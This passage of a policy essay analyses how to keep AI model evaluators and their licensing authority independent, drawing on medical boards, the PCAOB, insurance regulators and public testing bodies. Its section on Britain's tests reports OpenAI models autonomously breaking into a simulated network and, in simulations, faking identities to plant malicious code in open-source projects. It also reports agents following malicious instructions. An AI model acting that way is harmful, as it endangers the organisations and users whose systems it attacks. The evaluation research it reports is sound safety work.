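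The ruling helps people whom a board excludes, but it does almost nothing for patients when a board is too lenient with their doctor. It could hurt those patients if states respond by reducing the kind of independence that Law and Hansen linked to more discipline. A state could avoid this by closely supervising a board's decisions to keep competitors out while leaving the board free to punish misconduct.

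Medical boards are an imperfect guide to AI because they license practitioners, not evaluators. A patient harmed by a doctor has a reason to complain, but a developer has no such reason when its evaluator is lenient, and is much more likely to complain about a strict one. An AI authority that acted only on complaints would therefore hear mainly about strict evaluators, which it should want to keep. It would also face lobbying from developers, which are far richer than the evaluators it licensed.

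### The PCAOB's independence

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) because the accounting profession had failed to police itself. The board has five full-time members, and exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, they can't have practised as an accountant in the five years before taking office. Members can't share in an audit firm's profits or receive payments from one, except fixed payments such as a pension.

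The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, gets most of its money from a yearly levy on listed companies and brokers, so neither auditors nor Congress can cut off its funding by refusing to pay. It has no financial reason to impose fines, because they fund scholarships for accounting students. Research on its inspections suggests that this independence from the profession allowed it to improve auditing.

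The design gave the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board much less protection from the government. The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and rules, and can reduce or cancel its penalties. Under the original law, the SEC could dismiss a member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010. The president could also dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause, and the Court held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control.

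The PCAOB's leadership has since changed with each new administration. The SEC replaced all five members in 2017 and 2018, and removed the chairman, William Duhnke, in June 2021. In July 2025 the chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner at the audit firm EY, as her successor. The other members in July 2026 were Mark Calabria, George Botic and Steven Laughton (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*). Kyle Hauptman took the fifth seat on 10 August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). Of the five, only Botic had served under Williams.

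The PCAOB also came close to abolition. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. In June the Senate parliamentarian decided that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill. It would then have needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the Senate left it out.

The PCAOB has been shrinking since then. Its budget fell from about $400 million for 2025 to $362 million for 2026. In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027 and a plan for the years to 2030 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era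 Quality Control Rules*).

All of this makes the PCAOB's results, including the sharp fall in deficient audits in 2025, harder to trust. Auditors also have less to fear from a regulator that may soon get new leaders, lose funding or stop existing as a separate body. But this doesn't prove that auditors have captured the PCAOB, because an elected government may reasonably want cheaper and lighter regulation.

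### Protecting the Under Secretary

The licensing authority in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have less protection than the PCAOB.

| | Typical medical board | PCAOB | Under Secretary for AI Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board made up mostly of doctors | Five members, two of them accountants | One official |
| Who appoints them | The governor | The SEC | The Secretary of Commerce |
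| Fixed term | Usually several years | Five years | None |
| Main source of money | Doctors' licence fees | Levy on listed companies and brokers | Probably Congress's yearly budget |

A developer that couldn't persuade the Under Secretary could try the Secretary of Commerce or the president instead. The bill doesn't stop the Secretary from dismissing an Under Secretary for revoking a licence. The Secretary also decides whether to suspend a dangerous model, and must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice.

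Congress could forbid firing the licensing authority's head without good cause, but the courts might not uphold that. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021. A court might be more willing to uphold it for an official appointed by a department head, but the bill's drafters shouldn't rely on that. They could do more with rules that expose and deter political interference.

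**Outside members.** The bill requires procedures for forming expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. Each panel would cover one or more catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't specify who may sit on the panels, when the Under Secretary must consult one or whether the public can see the advice. General federal law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of views and limits members' conflicts of interest, but it allows waivers and closed meetings.

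Many of the people who know most about testing AI models work for developers or evaluators. If they controlled a panel, they might go easy on colleagues, as the boards Allensworth studied did, or refuse licences to new competitors, which would be especially harmful when there are so few evaluators. A majority of each panel should therefore come from other fields, such as biosecurity, computer security or accident investigation, and have no recent ties to developers or evaluators. People who currently work for either could still give evidence. Oshel and Steinbrook similarly think medical boards should have far fewer doctors and hire independent ones as consultants when a case needs them.

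**Secure funding.** Under the bill, large frontier developers would pay fees that cover only the cost of registering them. Licensing and overseeing IVOs would presumably depend on the money Congress approved each year. Developers that disliked a decision could lobby Congress to cut the licensing authority's budget, and the public would hardly notice.

A levy fixed in the law would be safer. If four very large developers each spent $3.3 billion a year on AI, roughly the minimum for that tier, a levy of 0.4% of that spending would raise about $53 million a year. The PCAOB's experience suggests that the law should also set the authority's budget for several years at a time, because a levy gives little protection if a political superior can cut that budget.

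A **cooling-off period** makes officials wait before they join a company they have overseen. The leak of PCAOB inspection lists to KPMG shows why this matters. Federal law makes many senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for the Under Secretary's staff, and general federal law mainly limits whether former officials can lobby their old colleagues, not whether they can take the job.

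The evidence suggests that cooling-off rules should be narrow. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them, but not those of other companies they rated. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that, overall, those who later left for private law firms had been more aggressive in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. Neither study tested a cooling-off period directly.

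An AI authority could bar staff, for a year or two after they leave, from joining any developer or evaluator whose cases they had handled. A ban on joining anyone in the industry would deter many of the specialists the authority needs, since developers pay so much more. The authority could also pay former staff during the restricted period.

**Duties to act or give reasons.** The bill requires revocation after certain findings, but an Under Secretary who makes no finding doesn't have to explain why. By contrast, the Secretary must publish any final order suspending a model, subject to redactions, and send Congress a copy with the reasons within three days. The Under Secretary must also review the coverage thresholds at least every two years and publish the basis for changing or keeping them.

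Licensing decisions could carry a similar duty. If a re-test contradicted an IVO on a serious matter, the Under Secretary could have 60 days to act or publish a reason for not acting. Since 1991, bank regulators have generally had 90 days to close a bank whose capital falls to a critical level, or justify another course in writing. The rule didn't prevent heavy losses in the 2008 crisis, partly because the trouble showed up in capital figures too late. An AI authority should therefore use early triggers, such as an IVO missing a planted failure, instead of waiting for an accident.

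Anthropic pays more attention to the danger of an authority that does too much. In its framework, it suggests making the agency go to court to impose penalties, limiting the agency to a list of specific violations, and holding equally capable models to the same standard. These limits would benefit Anthropic as a developer, but they would also protect any company that had annoyed a politician. They wouldn't help against an authority that does too little, because American courts rarely force an agency to bring a case.

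**Outside audit.** Section 7 of the bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report on IVOs every year, including any barriers to new evaluators, and to recommend changes. The GAO works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term, so the Commerce Department can't easily influence the report.

But section 7 covers the independence of IVOs, not that of the Under Secretary. The first report would also be due a year after the bill became law, about six months before any developer had to hire an IVO, so it could include little evidence of how licensing worked in practice.

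Congress could ask the GAO to examine the authority as well. Each year, the GAO could review every case in which a re-test contradicted an IVO and a random sample of other licensing decisions, and judge whether the Under Secretary handled them properly. It would need access to the confidential files and staff who understood them. It could also list the Under Secretary's meetings with developers and check whether complaints about strict evaluators led to action faster than evidence against lenient ones.

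The GAO can only recommend changes, and a yearly report may come too late to stop a bad decision. Under banking law, when a bank's collapse costs the public insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank. A similar rule for AI could require a review within six months of any serious incident involving a model that an IVO had passed. The review would cover the Under Secretary's decisions as well as the IVO's.

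## A publicly funded evaluator

Every safeguard discussed so far is designed for private evaluators. A government could instead test AI models with its own staff. A public evaluator has no client to lose, so most of *b*, the gain from a lenient report, disappears. Its staff can still save effort by testing less, and some may hope for a job with a developer. Like a licensing authority, the evaluator also depends on politicians for its money and its leaders.

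### Four roles

A public evaluator could replace private evaluators or work alongside them in one of three ways.

| Role | Effect on private evaluators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sole evaluator | They lose the market, or become its subcontractors | Nobody else is placed to notice its mistakes |
| One choice among several | They gain a competitor | Developers may never choose it |
| Second opinion | Their leniency is easier to expose | It costs more, because two teams do similar work |
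| Last resort | The authority can afford to close one of them | Its staff lose their skills if nobody needs them |

A sole public evaluator ends evaluator shopping because developers have nowhere else to go. They would instead put pressure on the people who run and fund it. In Strausz's model, a single certifier is the easiest to keep honest because it has the most profit to lose, but that argument doesn't apply to a body that makes no profit.

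A public evaluator that gives second opinions raises *p*, the chance that the authority discovers leniency and acts on it. Suppose it repeats a quarter of private evaluations and recognises 80% of the lenient ones it repeats, and the authority revokes the licence in half of those cases. Then *p* is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10%. If a licence is worth 40 million and there is no fine, this deters leniency only towards clients worth up to 4 million. For a client worth 8 million, the public evaluator would have to repeat half of all evaluations. Private evaluators might also relax if they expect the government to catch whatever they miss, so the authority should judge them on what they found themselves.

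An evaluator of last resort makes revocation a more believable threat because it takes on developers that have lost their private evaluator. If the authority were willing to revoke in 90% of proven cases instead of half, *p* in the same example would rise from 10% to 18% without any extra testing. But a body that works only in emergencies won't have a trained team ready when it is needed. A public evaluator that gives second opinions in ordinary times would already know the developers and their models, so it makes sense to combine the two roles.

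### Why a strict public option may attract no clients

Suppose private evaluators pass half of unsafe models, a public evaluator passes a tenth, and all of them pass every safe model. A developer that doubts its model is safe will prefer a private evaluator. A developer that is sure its model is safe expects to pass either way, so it has no reason to choose the tougher public evaluator unless someone rewards it for doing so.

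Customers could reward developers for choosing the public evaluator if they knew it was stricter and cared about the difference. The developer with the safest model would then choose it to show that its model was safe. Customers would suspect the other developers of hiding something, so the developer with the next safest model would follow. But customers have limited reason to care, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the model.

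The public evaluator could attract clients by being cheaper or faster. New Jersey pays for stations that test cars free of charge, and many drivers use them even though private garages sell the same test. But if the public evaluator's budget depends on how many developers choose it, it has the same reason to please them as a private firm does. A government could avoid this by assigning the public evaluator some models at random, or by sending it every model that might have a particularly dangerous ability.

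### The public evaluators that exist

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that can evaluate frontier models.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | The science department | The Commerce Department | The European Commission |
| Money | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Includes about €9 million for outside technical help |
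| Access to models | By agreement with developers | Mainly by agreement | Legal right to demand it |
| Power over developers | None | None of its own | The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The director who started in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

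The centre was still publishing in September 2025, when it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. That finding suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI, so its publication is weak evidence that the centre would have published an equally damaging one about an American developer.

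The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, it can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. Germany is planning its own institute, but according to LawAI, the government hasn't decided whether the institute should focus mainly on cybersecurity or on AI safety more broadly.

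### Britain's tests of OpenAI's models

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

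Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

These figures don't show that an ordinary customer could break into a real company. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The institute disclosed the mistake, but it shows that public evaluators also make errors and need someone to check their work.

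The institute has reported other worrying behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

The institute published all this while depending on OpenAI for access, which is encouraging. But its December results supported the "Critical" cyber risk rating that OpenAI had already given both Astra models. Its independence would be tested more if it found that a developer had wrongly called a model safe. The institute also reported what the models could do without judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release, which an IVO would have to do.

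### Proposals to make government testing compulsory

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part before releasing it, or pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

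The Department of Energy is a sensible place to run such tests. Its laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so they already have supercomputers and staff with security clearance. The bill's main weakness is that, as introduced, it requires developers to take part but sets no standard that a model must meet. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, takes up the same idea.

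Anthropic also describes a government evaluator as the ideal. It would like an agency that can test models' abilities and judge overall risk, taking into account likely threats and the developer's safeguards. Such an agency might eventually supplement or replace private evaluators.

This fits awkwardly with another of Anthropic's suggestions, that the enforcing agency shouldn't be able to punish a developer on the basis of its own view of the risk. Anthropic's list of violations includes an independent evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe. If the agency carried out that evaluation, it could punish a developer on the basis of its own view. A government could keep the limit by putting testing and enforcement in separate bodies.

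### When insurance regulators replaced the rating agencies

American insurers must hold capital in case their investments lose money. State regulators used to base the amount on credit agencies' ratings. After those ratings proved unreliable in the financial crisis, the regulators' national association, the NAIC, stopped using them for mortgage securities. It hired the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses, so the banks that issued the securities no longer chose who assessed their risk.

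The NAIC changed the standard as well as the evaluator. Suppose a security with a face value of $100 will probably repay only $70. An insurer that valued it at $70 in its accounts could now treat it as very safe and hold almost no capital against the risk that it would repay only $50. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, found that the reform effectively removed capital requirements for these securities, which saved insurers more than $18 billion at the time. Insurers became less willing to sell their poorly rated mortgage securities, which by 2015 made up 40% of the high-yield assets in their bond portfolios.

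An authority can remove a conflicted evaluator and still end up with a more lenient system. For AI, a government could hire excellent testers and then decide that a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe was acceptable.

The NAIC also employs its own analysts, who now give second opinions. Insurers hold many investments that an agency has rated privately. The analysts compared more than 100 of these ratings with their own grades for the same investments. The agencies' ratings were nearly three notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A−. This gap probably overstates how generous private ratings are in general, because insurers had most reason to buy one when they expected it to beat the analysts' grade.

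Since January 2026 the analysts have been able to challenge a private rating that differs from their own view by at least three notches. The insurer can respond and appeal. This wide margin avoids arguments over honest differences of opinion, but it lets an agency inflate a rating by two notches without risking a challenge.

### Central banks that grade companies themselves

When a commercial bank borrows from a central bank in the euro area, it can pledge its loans to companies as security. Several national central banks, including those of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, grade these companies in-house. A statistical model produces an initial grade from a company's accounts, and an analyst then reviews that grade.

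Besides the central bank's grades, commercial banks have been able to use an agency's ratings or, with permission, their own models. To limit shopping for lenient grades, the rules require each bank to pick a main source and keep it for at least a year. Every year the central banks compare each source's grades with actual defaults. The benchmark is a yearly default rate of 0.1% for the better grades and 0.4% for the lowest acceptable one.

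Banks use these public grades largely because most small companies have no agency rating, so there may be no lenient alternative. A public AI evaluator could have the same advantage in areas that private groups can't cover, such as tests that require classified knowledge of weapons. But central banks can lose money if they lend against a bad loan, which gives them a further reason to be accurate that an AI evaluator would lack.

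### Public and private vehicle testing

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed that emissions programmes that let garages both test and repair cars would be half as effective as those with separate testing stations. States objected, and in 1995 Congress stopped the agency from applying this discount automatically. Contractors ran many of the separate stations, so the dispute was less about private ownership than about the conflict of interest between testing and repairing. California, which scores its private garages, kept a mostly private system.

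Sweden ended a state-controlled monopoly on vehicle inspection in 2010. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, found that stations facing more local competition were more lenient. They did not compare public inspectors with private ones, but their study suggests that opening a public monopoly to competition can make inspections more lenient.

Northern Ireland kept a public monopoly on car testing, which caused a different problem. In January 2020 engineers found signs of cracking in 48 of the 55 vehicle lifts at government test centres, and most car tests stopped. Drivers couldn't go to a private garage, so the government had to exempt them from the test. If a sole AI evaluator had to stop work after a security breach, its government would also have to either delay every new model or let some through untested.

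### Which tests government should do itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, finance and telecommunications. It divided each audit into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

Public bodies did more of the work where:

- the information was sensitive
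- checking a company's claims was expensive
- the risks were uncertain
- failures could badly hurt outsiders.

Regulators were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. For example, aviation regulators took part in all three steps, while the regulator for radio device security only supervised the private bodies that collected and judged the evidence.

Frontier AI meets all these conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators, under public supervision, would run tests that only require querying a model and would audit governance and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

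The study describes who does the work in each industry but doesn't measure whether the arrangement succeeds. Aviation is a warning, because the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

Leaving the assessment of governance to private evaluators is also debatable, since state and federal bank examiners disagreed most about the quality of management. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could more easily be generous about the company's safety culture than about whether a model could complete a particular cyberattack. A public evaluator could help judge governance even if private teams collected the evidence.

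### Pay, speed and access

Public bodies struggle to match developers' pay. The UK institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, while developers pay some researchers many times that. It has still recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, perhaps because few other jobs allow someone to test several companies' unreleased models. Britain's example is less useful to a body with little money. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 33 people and no computing. A staff of 200 would cost $60 million a year.

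The UK institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI released the model in mid-November. That is quick, especially given governments' reputation for being slow, but too late to inform the decision to release the model. The institute's tests also become outdated quickly. Both Astra models have now beaten its hardest test network every time, so that network can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute admitted the pace of progress had caught it off guard.

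Dependence on voluntary access is a more serious weakness. OpenAI let the institute test models without their safeguards, but it had no legal duty to. After a critical report, a developer could shorten the next test or end the arrangement. Britain could pass a law requiring access, but its government would have less influence over an American company than the US government has.

The American government could also interfere. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is not publicly known whether the government's testing framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

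A public evaluator can do some work without permission from the companies it evaluates. The US road safety agency buys cars from dealers for its crash-test ratings, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. An AI evaluator could likewise test released models through ordinary customer accounts. This would show how well the safeguards on released models work, but not what an unreleased model could do or what happens when someone steals a model and removes its safeguards.

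### The secret American testing framework

The most serious objection to a public evaluator is that politicians may tell it what to find, or use its work to reward or punish companies. Events in the United States in 2026 make this objection hard to dismiss.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers could then volunteer unreleased models for review. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing.

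Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the publicly available version, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models (Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

The government's reason was national security. The concern had some basis, since Anthropic had announced in April that an earlier Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing those concerns. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained the controls to the company.

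OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July.

Critics suspected a political motive for the action against Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department over limits on military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and part of that feud. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become a compulsory approval process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar case from the left, but accepted that the action against Mythos may have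 been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The framework remains secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain it. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In October it withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government claimed legal exemptions for the framework covering classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents.

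Secrecy is reasonable for the questions in the cyber test, but it is much harder to justify for basic rules such as which models the framework covers, how long a review may take and how a developer can object.

None of this proves that a government tester gave a biased result. Nobody outside the government knows which tests, if any, led to the June controls, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was justified or vindictive. That is a strong reason to require publication in any law that creates a public evaluator. Private evaluators wouldn't have prevented the controls, since the Commerce Department already had the power to impose them. But a published report from a private evaluator could have given Anthropic, Congress or a court something to compare with the government's claims.

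CAISI has moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to White House staff. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, some people think the closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

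The UK institute is also part of a government department, and a future minister could direct it in the same way. A law could protect a public evaluator by fixing its budget for several years and requiring it to publish its main results, except for dangerous details, within weeks. The official with power to block a model should work outside the evaluator and should have to explain any decision that departs from its findings. Developers should be able to challenge that decision quickly in court.

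Private evaluators could also check the public evaluator's work by repeating some of its tests under the same secrecy rules. If their results differed, an inspector general or a committee of Congress could ask why.
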